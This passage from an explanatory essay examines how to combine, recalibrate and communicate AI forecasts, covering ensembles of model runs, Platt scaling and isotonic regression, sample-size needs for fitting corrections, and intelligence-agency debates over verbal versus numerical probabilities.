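A single run scores 0.270 and the average of ten runs scores 0.261, but averaging more runs can't bring the score below 0.260. Of that 0.260, 0.25 is unavoidable and the other 0.01 comes from the runs' shared bias, which averaging doesn't remove.

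### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is too cautious

Averaging calibrated forecasts can produce an underconfident one. Suppose half of all events of some kind happen, and two calibrated forecasters with independent evidence each say either 70% or 30%. If both say 70%, the mean is 70%, but their combined evidence justifies about 84%. Starting from even odds, each forecast multiplies the odds by 7/3, which gives 49 to 9.

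The forecasters agree 58% of the time, and their mean forecast is then about 14 points too close to 50%. When they disagree, the mean is 50%, which is correct. Averaging therefore worsens calibration, raising the expected calibration error (ECE) from zero for each forecaster to 0.084 for the mean. It still improves accuracy, lowering the Brier score from 0.210 for either forecaster alone to 0.193.

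If two forecasters both give 70% after reading the same reports, their agreement adds no evidence and the average should stay at 70%. Ten runs of one model on the same articles are close to this case, while ten agents that search the news separately may find different evidence. How far an average should be moved away from 50% therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasts share.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo et al., 2026) traces the calibration problem to statistical work from 2010. It also cites a 2014 paper that gives another reason for sharpening averages (moving them towards 0% or 100%), which is that probabilities can't go beyond those limits. A forecast that should be 97% can be at most 3 points too high but much further too low, so random errors pull the average towards the middle.

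### Repeated runs of one model

Alur and colleagues compared several ways of combining ten runs of Bridgewater's forecasting system on ForecastBench questions. Their report presents the results in two tables, which give different scores for a single forecast.

| | Brier score | Single forecast in the same table |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of ten | 0.1140 | 0.1182 |
| Median of ten | 0.1138 | 0.1182 |
| Supervisor picks one of the ten | 0.1191 | 0.1199 |
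| Supervisor reads all ten, without searching | 0.1168 | 0.1199 |
| Supervisor searches to settle disagreements | 0.1125 | 0.1199 |

The searching supervisor scored 0.0015 better than the mean, but the two single-forecast baselines differ by 0.0017, so its advantage could be due to chance in which runs went into each comparison. The other two supervisors' results are more informative, because both did worse than the simple mean. Alur and colleagues read the reasoning of a model asked to weigh the forecasts and found that it gave too much weight to outliers.

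If 0.1182 is close to the average score of the ten runs, the identity also implies that the runs typically differed from their mean by about 6.5 percentage points, given the gain of 0.0042. On a separate set of 1,610 prediction-market questions, the score improved sharply from one run to five but only modestly from five to fifteen.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues measured the calibration of a baseline that took the median of seven runs of the untrained model. On Metaculus questions, taking the median improved the Brier score slightly but worsened calibration, raising ECE from 0.218 to 0.229. On the machine-written questions, both measures got slightly worse.

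With 293 Metaculus questions, an increase of about one point in ECE could be due to chance. But if random variation between runs had caused most of the original 22-point error, taking the median of the runs should have reduced it substantially. Most of the error was therefore probably common to all the runs. Training the same model on outcomes, by contrast, halved the error.

Sarfati and colleagues showed a shared error more directly by running Eternis-Forecaster 8B at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, drawing ten answers to each of 296 free-answer questions at every setting. As the temperature rose to about 1.6, self-consistency fell from 66% to 30%, but accuracy stayed at about 37% and average stated confidence near 50%.

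Averaging the stated confidences would leave the model's 13-point overconfidence in place, because it was overconfident by about the same amount however much its answers varied. The share of answers that agree is not a good substitute for stated confidence, since it depends heavily on the sampling temperature. It would overstate the chance that an answer was right by almost 30 points at the lowest temperature and understate it at 1.6.

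Another option is to count each run's confidence only toward the answer it gave, then average over all runs. If 66% of runs name the same person with 50% confidence, that person gets 33%; if 30% of runs do, the person gets 15%. An operator who pools answers this way would have to set a fixed temperature first and then check the results against outcomes.

### Averages across different models

Different models have different training data, so their errors may be less correlated than those of repeated runs of one model. Averaging helps less when errors are more correlated. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.2, averaging five forecasts reduces the variance of the error to 36% of that of a single forecast. If the correlation is 0.8, the variance falls only to 84%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that research on AI forecasting has concentrated on accuracy and paid little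 attention to this correlation.

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early test. It took the median of 12 models' forecasts on 31 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament, using models that ranged from GPT-4 down to ones with 7 billion parameters. The median was more accurate than always saying 50% and not significantly different in accuracy from the median of the tournament's 925 human forecasters. With only 31 questions, though, the test could have missed a sizeable difference.

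The models also shared a bias toward "yes". Their average forecast was significantly above 50%, although the questions resolved almost evenly between "yes" and "no". Schoenegger and colleagues call this tendency to agree with what a question proposes an acquiescence effect. Averaging in more models with the same tendency would not remove the bias.

In the paper's second experiment, GPT-4 and Claude 2 revised their forecasts after seeing the median human forecast. This improved their accuracy by 17% to 28%, but simply averaging the human and machine forecasts gave better results.

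More recently, Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic tested which models to combine. They had five models forecast 113 Metaculus questions from 2025, then compared 101 mixes of five forecasts drawn from those models. The best mix used two forecasts from a model that Mantic had trained to forecast and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but removing it from the combined forecast lowered the score most, by 1.7 points on a scale where a forecast of 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that either could replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best mix on the same questions they used to score it and give no margins of error, so the exact gains are uncertain.

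Differences between models also seem to matter when the models discuss a question. In one study that Xu and colleagues review, discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model. Giving each participant different evidence also helped prevent participants from copying one another.

### What two weaker models can do

A September 2026 study by Peng and colleagues is the largest test of whether averages of different models' forecasts are well calibrated. It used ForecastBench forecasts from 70 models, sorted into 16 overlapping groups whose members had answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. In each group, the researchers set aside the model with the best Brier score and paired the others, for 1,121 pairs in total. They combined the forecasts in each pair using either a simple mean or a weighted sum, fitting the weights on half of the questions.

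| Share of pairs | Simple mean | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score at least as good as both members' | 66% | 95.7% |
| ECE at least as good as both members' | 42% | 63% |
| Brier score at least as good as the group's best model | 6% | 28% |

In most pairs, at least one model was better calibrated than the simple mean of the two models' forecasts. Averaging a well-calibrated model's probabilities with another model's could therefore make them less reliable.

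In the paper's main result, a pair of weaker models matched or beat the best model in 11 of the 16 groups. Peng and colleagues picked those pairs by their test scores, so a user choosing in advance would do less well. Adding a third model raised the count to 12 groups, and with four or five models it was 11 again.

The fitted weights don't have to add up to one, so they can do more than average the forecasts. For the best pairs in nine of the groups, they added up to between 0.66 and 0.80. With a total of 0.66, two forecasts of 70% become 46%, so the rule was also correcting forecasts that were too high. These nine groups include all five in which the researchers report the clearest gains. In the other seven groups, which contain the newest models, the weights added up to about one.

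Combining models improved forecasts in most groups beyond what correcting one model at a time achieved. After Platt scaling, the best of the weaker models matched the group's top model in seven groups, but matched the best pair in only two. Combining models helped more in finance than in politics, where the best single models were already much more accurate.

### Agreement across related questions

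Repeated forecasts of one event can agree with each other and still conflict with forecasts of related events. If a model gives a 70% chance of a ceasefire by 30 June and a 60% chance of one by 31 December, at least one figure is wrong, because a ceasefire that meets the earlier deadline also meets the later one. Comparing related forecasts can reveal this kind of error before the outcome is known.

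Asking related questions can also reveal a bias that repeated runs of one question would miss. Suppose a model gives a ceasefire a 70% chance and, asked separately, gives no ceasefire 45%. The second answer implies a 55% chance of a ceasefire, so averaging the two gives 62.5%. If the model adds 7.5 points to whichever outcome it is asked about, this average removes the bias completely, while asking the original question ten more times would leave it in place.

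A simple repair is to change the probabilities as little as possible to satisfy the rules. The two ceasefire dates would then both get 65%. As a set, the repaired figures can't be further from the true probabilities than the originals were, measured by squared distance, but either figure can get worse. If the true probabilities were 70% for June and 85% for December, the repair would have changed a correct June forecast from 70% to 65%.

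Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, try to decide which figure to change by using the reasoning behind each forecast. Their method works in three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes questions related to the original. They cover its opposite, a full set of alternative outcomes where possible, and a chain of events in which each implies the next.
2. GPT-5.1 searches the news and forecasts each question separately.
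3. A smaller Qwen model reads all the forecasts and their reasoning, then gives a revised probability for each question.

The researchers fine-tuned the Qwen model on earlier ForecastBench questions. The training gave roughly equal weight to penalties for its Brier score, violations of the rules, and large departures from GPT-5.1's forecasts. They tested it on 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026. The table shows changes from a single GPT-5.1 forecast, so negative figures are improvements. The last column covers the rules that the probabilities of an event and its opposite, or of a full set of alternatives, must add up to 100%.

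| | Brier score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| Mean of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest change that obeys the rules | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the numbers consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
| Full method without the penalty for violations | −9.7% | −52% |
| Full method without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Trained model reads ten runs of one question | −8.9% | −58% |

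The full method lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138, while averaging ten runs lowered it to 0.142. This difference in accuracy is not statistically significant (p = 0.21), so the full method's only clear advantage over averaging is its consistency.

Averaging reduces random errors but not errors that recur in every run. In GPT-5.1's single forecasts, the probabilities of an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 points more or less than 100%. Averaging ten runs cut the squared error in this total by 76%. If the errors were purely random, it would have fallen by 90%, so most of this inconsistency was random. For sets of three or more alternatives, the total was typically off by 47 points and averaging cut the squared error by only 21%, so GPT-5.1 was making much the same mistake in every run.

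Consistency doesn't seem to have made the forecasts more accurate. Removing the penalty for consistency violations didn't worsen the Brier score, nor did replacing the related questions with ten runs of the original one. Removing the reasoning eliminated most of the gain. The accuracy seems to come from a model that reads several lines of reasoning and has learned from past outcomes which to rely on. The related questions mainly keep its answers from contradicting one another.

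## Whether a correction fitted to past events holds for later ones

A recalibration map relies on a model's future errors resembling its past ones. Two papers tested this by applying the same map, Platt scaling with a fixed slope of 1.73, to different forecasters. It improved the Brier score of Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster from 0.1140 to 0.1076. In November 2026, Yuan and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Bridgewater's, applied it to a GPT-5.1 forecaster, and its score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

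### What differed between the two tests

| | AIA Forecaster | GPT-5.1 forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Model | o3 | GPT-5.1 |
| Forecast corrected | mean of ten runs | single run |
| Questions | 498, from July 2024 | 1,587, from May to July 2026 |
| Weight of prediction-market questions | 15% | 50% |
| Change in Brier score | −0.0064 | +0.0025 |

Averaging is probably the most important difference. A mean of several forecasts tends to be too cautious, so sharpening suits it. The slope of 1.73 (√3) itself comes from a 2022 paper by Neyman and Roughgarden on combining the forecasts of several experts. (Yuan and colleagues describe their input as an ensemble mean, but its score is that of their single forecasts. Their ten-run mean scored 0.1417.)

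Single runs also contain random error, which sharpening magnifies. If two runs of a model give 40% and 60%, a slope of 1.73 moves them to 33% and 67%. GPT-5.1's runs typically differed from their mean by about 10 percentage points, judging by how much averaging improved the score. The figure for Bridgewater's system was about 6.5 points.

The prompt, which described GPT-5.1 as a well-calibrated forecaster and warned that the scoring would penalize overconfidence, may also have mattered. Applying the 1.73 slope to GPT-5.1's ten-run mean would show how much of the contrast comes from averaging and how much from the model, prompt and questions, but nobody has published that result.

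Neither paper gives a margin of error for these changes. If the outcomes were independent and the forecasts were spread evenly over 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the standard error would be about 0.0025 in each test. Bridgewater's gain is about two and a half standard errors, but GPT-5.1's loss is only about one. The evidence that the slope helped Bridgewater's forecasts more than GPT-5.1's is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harmed GPT-5.1's.

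The loss doesn't show that GPT-5.1 was overconfident, either. Sharpening perfectly calibrated forecasts that had the same spread would worsen their score by about 0.0075, three times the observed loss. A milder slope, such as 1.2, might have improved the GPT-5.1 forecasts.

Sharpening also made related forecasts less consistent. For GPT-5.1, the squared error in the total probability of an event and its opposite rose by 61%. If a model gives 65% to a ceasefire and, asked separately, 65% to no ceasefire, the total is 130% instead of 100%. Sharpening raises each figure to just under 75% and the total to 149%.

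A correction is specific to the whole set-up that produced the forecasts, including the model, the prompt, the search tool and the number of runs averaged. If an operator replaces the model, or stops averaging runs to save money, the new set-up has no track record, and the old correction may not fit it. Comparing corrected and uncorrected scores on new outcomes before relying on the old correction would show whether it still helps.

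### Which of Bridgewater's gains survived a change of questions

Alur and colleagues also fitted several maps to data from two sources. One was the test benchmark itself, where they corrected each question's probability with a map fitted on the other questions. The other was an older forecasting benchmark from 2024. The linear map multiplies each probability by one constant and adds another. The last column, which is not in their report, gives the share of the improvement that remained when the map came from the older benchmark.

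| | Fixed slope | Fitted on same benchmark | Fitted on older benchmark | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 | 52% |
| Average of log-odds, sharpened | 0.1085 | – | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 | 14% |
| Linear map | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 | 71% |
| No correction | 0.1140 | – | – | – |

All three fitted maps still helped on later events, but isotonic regression lost nearly all of its gain, probably because it had fitted irregularities specific to the older benchmark. The linear map kept the largest share of its gain, though that gain was the smallest to begin with. Platt scaling kept about half of its gain and still had the best score of the three.

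The fixed slope, which used no past outcomes, beat every map fitted on the older benchmark. That could be partly luck, since the formula was chosen in advance and happened to suit these questions. The best slope for the AIA Forecaster in hindsight was 2.27, which would have improved the score only modestly more.

The best slope for the superforecasters' median forecasts on the same benchmark was 1.72, so the human forecasts also needed sharpening, though less than the model's. Part of this need may therefore come from combining several forecasts, or from the benchmark's questions, rather than from hedging specific to language models.

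### Later questions and a new platform

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* provides a larger test of whether corrections last. It fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on 1,917 Metaculus and Polymarket questions that resolved between April and July 2025. It then tested these corrections on 1,614 questions from the same two platforms, which resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, and on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a platform not used for fitting.

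The paper's own method, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, is a small Llama model that takes the question and the initial forecast as input. It returns a distribution over possible probabilities, built from beta curves, and the mean is the corrected forecast. It was trained on 7,824 earlier questions.

| | Later questions: Brier score | ECE | Kalshi: Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, uncorrected | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
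| Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.079 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.137 | 0.040 | 0.244 | 0.141 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.059 |
| Qwen3-8B, uncorrected | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.258 | 0.116 |
| Platt scaling | 0.151 | 0.094 | 0.258 | 0.146 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.141 | 0.054 | 0.258 | 0.152 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.137 | 0.050 | 0.235 | 0.061 |

The simple maps continued to work well over the following six months on the same platforms. They also worked for a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, where Platt scaling reduced the ECE from 0.104 to 0.034. On Kalshi, however, both maps made calibration worse.

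Differences in how often events happen probably explain much of this failure. After Platt scaling, Qwen3-32B picked the right outcome on 83% of the later questions but only 60% of the Kalshi ones. Since it was weak on both at separating events that happened from those that didn't, it probably got most of its right answers on the original platforms by predicting "no" for events that rarely happened. A correction fitted there lowers forecasts, and it lowers them too far on a platform where more events happen. If about 17% of the original events happened, always predicting 17% would score 0.141, so the 0.142 after Platt scaling may reflect little more than the base rate.

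The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator can make different corrections for different kinds of question, which may be why it still worked on Kalshi. But it also makes forecasts itself. Given only the question, it scored 0.140, close to the 0.137 it reached when also given Qwen3-8B's initial forecast. Claude's initial forecast made more difference, lowering the score to about 0.126.

Outcomes alone can determine the mean of a beta curve but not its width. For example, Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 60%, so they receive the same penalty whether or not the event happens, but their standard deviations are about 7 and 20 percentage points. The researchers therefore also trained the calibrator to match the spread of individual human forecasts on Metaculus. Polymarket has no individual forecasts, so they used the spread of its prices over time.

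Adding human forecasts improved Claude's Brier score only from 0.128 to 0.125 and slightly worsened ECE for the two Qwen models. These differences are about as large as the variation between training runs. The clearer benefit came from the width, which predicted large forecasting errors more consistently than the models' stated confidence did. An analyst could use the width as one input when rating analytic confidence.

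### Correcting a model that has already learned from outcomes

The same data helps answer whether an untrained model could have done as well with a simple correction, which the studies of outcome training left open. On the later questions, the untrained Qwen3-32B scored 0.137 after isotonic regression, the same as the version trained in *Future-as-Label*. The trained version discriminated slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.677 compared with 0.662.

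Isotonic regression improved the trained model's score only slightly, from 0.137 to 0.134, and Platt scaling made it slightly worse. Isotonic regression improved OpenForecaster 8B's score more, from 0.157 to 0.139. Outcome training therefore doesn't always make a later correction unnecessary.

This comparison gives recalibration an advantage, because the maps were fitted on questions from the test platforms, while *Future-as-Label* trained on questions generated from news articles. But training didn't always help on a new platform either. On Kalshi, the trained 32B model scored 0.258, worse than the untrained model and worse than always answering 50%.

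### Separate corrections for each source

A single map can't fix a model that is overconfident about one kind of event and too cautious about another. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found this pattern on ForecastBench, where forecasts tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions but underconfident on questions from DBnomics, an economic database. He tried hierarchical Platt scaling, which uses one slope a and one shift b for all questions plus a small adjustment δ for each source:

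corrected probability = σ(az + b + δ)

A penalty on the square of each δ keeps it near zero unless the source's outcomes give good reason to move it. Murphy measured the results with the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. For Kimi K2.5 without access to market prices, ordinary Platt scaling raised the index by 1.48 points and the hierarchical version by 1.80. With market prices in the prompt, the gains were 0.72 and 0.98. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, he found no statistically clear overall gain.

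The method thus helped one model more clearly than another, much as the fixed slope did. Even the gains for Kimi, which come from preliminary tests, may be overstated. Murphy notes that he held out one forecast at a time when fitting the maps, so the fitting data could still include forecasts of the same question for other dates.

### Refitting as outcomes arrive

Holding out one question at a time also allows the correction for an earlier forecast to be fitted to later outcomes, which a working system would not have. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, avoided this by replaying 4,974 questions in date order and using only the outcomes available on the date of each forecast.

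The system combines an existing forecast, from a market, a crowd or a statistical model, with forecasts from four language models. It returns the existing forecast unchanged until 150 questions have resolved. After that it fits weights for all sources together and for each source separately, and mixes the two. A source with n resolved questions gets this much of its own fit:

n / (n + 50)

Isotonic regression then corrects the combined forecast, again using only past outcomes. This last step lowered the Brier score from 0.0738 to 0.0732, an improvement of less than 1%. The full system beat a recalibrated version of the existing forecasts by 0.0025. On 1,173 later questions that the researchers had set aside, the advantage was 0.0023, but its 95% interval just included zero.

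The evidence on armed conflict is more limited. On 72 questions from ACLED, a project that records political violence, the system scored 0.0059 better than the recalibrated statistical forecasts, but the interval ran from 0.0006 worse to 0.0124 better. These results are for the whole combination, so they don't show what recalibration alone would do for a language model's conflict forecasts.

### Conflict reports are not conflict forecasts

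In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) recalibrated language models on conflict data, but the models classified reported events rather than forecasting new ones. The models read ACLED's descriptions of events in Nigeria and Cameroon and assigned each event to one of six categories, such as battles, protests or violence against civilians. Muki and Owolabi corrected the models' confidence using isotonic regression and temperature scaling, then assessed the results with Brier scores.

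The test used questions whose answers already existed, so it can't show whether a model is right to give a 70% probability of violence next month.

The study found a reason a correction might not last, even for classification. Adding phrases that cast an armed actor as illegitimate changed up to 67% of some models' labels for Cameroon and up to 34% for Nigeria. A correction fitted on one news source's reports might therefore fail on another's if the second uses more loaded language.

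### How many resolved questions a fit needs

Platt scaling has two parameters to estimate, the slope and the shift, and errors in them can cost more than the correction gains. Suppose a calibrated model's forecasts are spread evenly over 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and n independent questions have resolved. If p is a forecast and z its log-odds, the standard errors are approximately

shift: 1 / √(n × average of p(1 − p)) = 1 / √(0.17n)

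slope: 1 / √(n × average of p(1 − p)z²) = 1 / √(0.234n)

A small error in log-odds changes a probability p by about p(1 − p) times that error. Squaring these changes and averaging them over the five forecast levels shows that fitting both parameters adds about 0.32/n to the expected Brier score.

| Resolved questions | Standard error of slope | Standard error of shift | Added Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
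| 25 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.013 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.003 |
| 200 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.002 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.001 |

Sharpening improved the score of Bridgewater's system by 0.0064. With 50 resolved questions, the error from fitting the correction would have cancelled that gain. With 200, about three quarters of the gain would remain. A badly calibrated model needs fewer questions. Platt scaling improved Claude Sonnet 4's score by 0.017, which would exceed the fitting error after about 20 questions. For a reasonably good forecaster, 100 to 200 independent questions seems a sensible minimum, and the threshold of 150 that Tiwari and colleagues chose falls within that range.

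Fitting a correction for rare events requires more questions. If every forecast is near 10% and the slope is fixed, 100 questions give an estimate of the shift with a standard error of about 0.33 in log-odds. An error of that size in either direction would move a corrected probability of 10% to about 7% or 13%.

Questions about the same crisis also count for less than their number suggests. With a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes in the same crisis, 200 questions divided equally among 20 unrelated crises are worth about 105 independent ones. (That figure is only a rough guide for the slope, which also depends on how forecasts vary within each crisis.)

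If an agency has 12 regions with 25 resolved judgements each, fitting a separate correction for each region would raise the expected Brier score by about 0.013, twice the amount by which sharpening lowered it for Bridgewater. Fitting one correction to all 300 judgements would raise the expected score by only about 0.001 if the judgements were independent, but would miss any real differences between regions.

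The agency could compromise by applying the n / (n + 50) rule to regions. With 25 resolved judgements per region, each region's own fit would get a weight of one third. If the slope was 0.7 for one region and 1.3 for all regions together, the agency would use 1.1 for that region. With only five resolved judgements, a region's own fit would get a weight of 9%, so its correction would come almost entirely from the fit to all regions.

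Model updates worsen the shortage of resolved outcomes. An agency that resolves 300 judgements a year and changes models every six months would have only about 150 outcomes for each model, many of them arriving after the model had been replaced. Before each switch, it could have the new model forecast open questions alongside the old one, so that both have forecasts on the same events. Until enough of those events resolve, the agency would do better to leave the new model's probabilities uncorrected than to assume that the slope fitted to the old model still applies.

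## What is lost when a probability becomes a word

A reader who sees only the word can't tell that a correction has moved a ceasefire forecast from 70% to 75%, because both are "likely" on the US scale. Intelligence agencies have argued for decades about whether to print the number alongside the word.

Advocates of numerical probabilities often cite the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, which Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave a group of Cuban exiles about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro, but in their report to President Kennedy they wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the phrase meant the odds were favourable.

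Numbers also make forecasters accountable. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, depending on context. Someone who uses the phrase is hard to prove wrong, and can always claim that the event almost happened or still will.

Defenders of verbal probabilities reply that world politics doesn't allow such precision. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading intelligence textbook, asked how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, other than in the analyst's greater conviction, when both rest on gut feeling. Some also fear that numbers encourage overconfidence. If they do, rounding them into words could make forecasts more accurate.

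Analysts also have practical reasons for preferring words to numbers. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, reports that people find words easier and more natural. Canadian analysts also worried that managers would use numbers to grade their performance. This worry is no reason to leave a language model's numbers out of a report, because the model's users need to know how well it performs.

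### The 1976 trial of percentages

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried stating probabilities as percentages in January 1976. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) attributes the trial mainly to pressure from Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Ellsworth, who disliked vague phrases such as "it is believed". Samuel Wilson, who became the agency's director that May, thought that if weather forecasters could be more precise, analysts could too.

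In selected reports, analysts gave the probability of a judgment as a percentage and rated their confidence in the source material from A to C. The trial kept likelihood separate from the quality of the evidence, as US rules now require. The agency surveyed 750 readers. Only 128 replied, but most favoured the percentages and few liked the letters.

In July 1976, the agency dropped the letters and began giving percentages for all major judgments in its Defense Intelligence Notices, one of its main series of reports. The practice continued until at least August 1977, and probably for two more years in some form.

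Marchio found no definitive explanation of why the practice ended. Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. A study that April, based on interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence, found little demand for numerical scales. Some analysts thought the percentages implied more precision than their evidence justified. Don Mathis, who wrote some of the notices, blamed too little training and a failure to track which judgments proved right. The survey had shown that readers liked the percentages, but without a record of which judgments proved right, nobody could tell whether the percentages were calibrated.

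The agency later turned against the idea. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) quotes a January 2015 DIA memorandum in which the agency said it "does not condone" using percentages to express likelihood.

### What rounding costs

Friedman, Baker and their co-authors tested Lowenthal's objection on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The forecasts came from 1,832 people who, between 2011 and 2015, answered 380 yes/no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

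The researchers replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its range on several scales, then measured how much the Brier score rose on each question. On the US official scale, for example, a forecast of 60% or 75% became 67.5%. The table shows the average percentage increase, so higher figures mean a greater loss of accuracy.

| | Brier score before rounding | US official scale | Seven equal ranges | Three ranges | Two ranges |
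|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236% | 562% |

The three ranges represent reports that state only low, moderate or high confidence, and the two ranges represent phrases such as "we assess", from which a reader learns little more than that a judgment is probably true.

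Superforecasters lost the most because their fine distinctions carried the most information. Questions on which they were almost perfect somewhat inflate their average losses, since even a tiny loss on those questions is a large percentage. Their median loss on the official scale was only 1.7%.

Rounding to the official scale made most forecasters only slightly less accurate. A 0.7% loss on a Brier score of 0.153 is about 0.001, while sharpening improved the score of Bridgewater's system by 0.0064. The official scale also did better than seven equal ranges, probably because its end ranges are narrow. With equal ranges, the lowest covers 0% to 14%, so a 1% forecast becomes 7%. The leading AI forecasting systems now score about as well as superforecasters, so rounding may also reduce their accuracy more than it reduces an ordinary forecaster's.

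### Two ceasefires under one word

Suppose a model gives one ceasefire a 57% chance and another 78%, and both probabilities are calibrated. Both fall in the US range for "likely", so a reader who sees only that word and uses the midpoint of the range will give each ceasefire 67.5%. That is 10.5 points from either forecast, and the expected Brier score rises by the square of that distance, 0.105² ≈ 0.011.

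| Model's forecast | Expected score with the number | Expected score with the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 0.245 | 0.256 |
| 78% | 0.172 | 0.183 |

The average score gets about 5% worse. A reader who sees only the word also can't tell that the first ceasefire is about twice as likely to fail as the second (43% compared with 22%).

If the model makes equal numbers of these two forecasts, 67.5% of its "likely" events will happen. The word is then perfectly calibrated, and all the loss is in resolution, the part of the Brier score that rewards telling cases apart. But if both kinds of ceasefire actually happened 67.5% of the time, the difference between the model's two numbers would be noise, and replacing both with 67.5% would improve the score by 0.011.

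For calibrated forecasts spread evenly over a range of width w, the average loss is w²/12. The loss is 0.005 for "likely", which covers 25 percentage points, and 0.0001 for "almost certain", which covers four.

### How people read the words

These calculations assume that readers use the official midpoints, but many readers don't stay within the official ranges even when they can look them up. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) analysed how people read eight sentences from an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) report. The readers could consult the panel's table of definitions, in which "very likely" means more than 90%. Only 27% of British estimates and 25% of Australian ones fell within the official ranges.

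The researchers then used two methods to build new ranges from how Americans understood the same words. The better method's ranges contained 50% of the British estimates and 45% of the Australian ones. A scale based on ordinary usage therefore helps, but people disagree too much for any scale to fit everyone.

Intelligence analysts also often interpret probability terms differently from their official scales. When 27 British analysts judged which probabilities fitted each term, 56% of their readings matched the British scale of the time, 53% matched the US scale, and 79% matched ranges based on Canadian analysts' usage.

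Analysts' own vocabulary varies even more. Dhami showed 26 British analysts pictures of a spinner with between 0% and 100% of its area shaded black, and asked them to describe in words the chance of landing on black. They used 145 different phrases for 11 proportions. "Likely" covered 60% to 80%, "unlikely" 10% to 40%, and "possible" 10% to 60%. None used "realistic possibility", an official British term.

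That term also caused problems in a more recent study, *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025). In it, 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets saw a chart that used English likelihood terms to describe how likely people were to belong to an insurgent group. The participants turned each term into a percentage.

| | Midpoint of the British range | Median reading |
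|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 2.5% | 30% |
| Highly unlikely | 15% | 10% |
| Realistic possibility | 45% | 60% |
| Likely | 65% | 70% |
| Almost certain | 97.5% | 95% |

The typical reader interpreted "remote chance" as a probability twelve times its official midpoint, and rated it as more likely than "highly unlikely". Such a reader could greatly overestimate a small risk even if the model's forecast was accurate.

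Readers' own opinions can also affect what they think a report means. In a study discussed in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, people estimated the probabilities that intelligence reports implied. Their estimates were strongly correlated with their own forecasts, so they may have read their own views into the reports. Belem and colleagues found a similar bias in language models.

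It is less clear whether printing the range beside the word solves the problem. Dhami and colleagues conclude from earlier research that attaching numerical ranges to words has been largely ineffective, partly because people find it hard to suppress the meanings they usually give those words. However, the climate readers had to consult a separate table, which takes more effort than reading a range in the sentence.

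Ho and colleagues recommend combining words with numerical ranges when the evidence doesn't justify numbers alone, and narrowing the range when the writer can be more precise. A model that already has a probability can write "likely (about 70%)", so the reader doesn't have to remember what range "likely" stands for.

If a model chooses a probability word freely instead of converting a number to a word with a fixed table, its interpretation of the word adds a second source of error to the reader's.

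### How numbers change decisions

Critics fear that percentages give decision-makers a false sense of rigour. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this with 407 national security officials and 3,017 people recruited online. In one experiment, participants decided whether to support a hostage rescue, a drone strike or aid to local security forces. Some saw probabilities in words, while others saw numbers, such as 65% instead of "likely".

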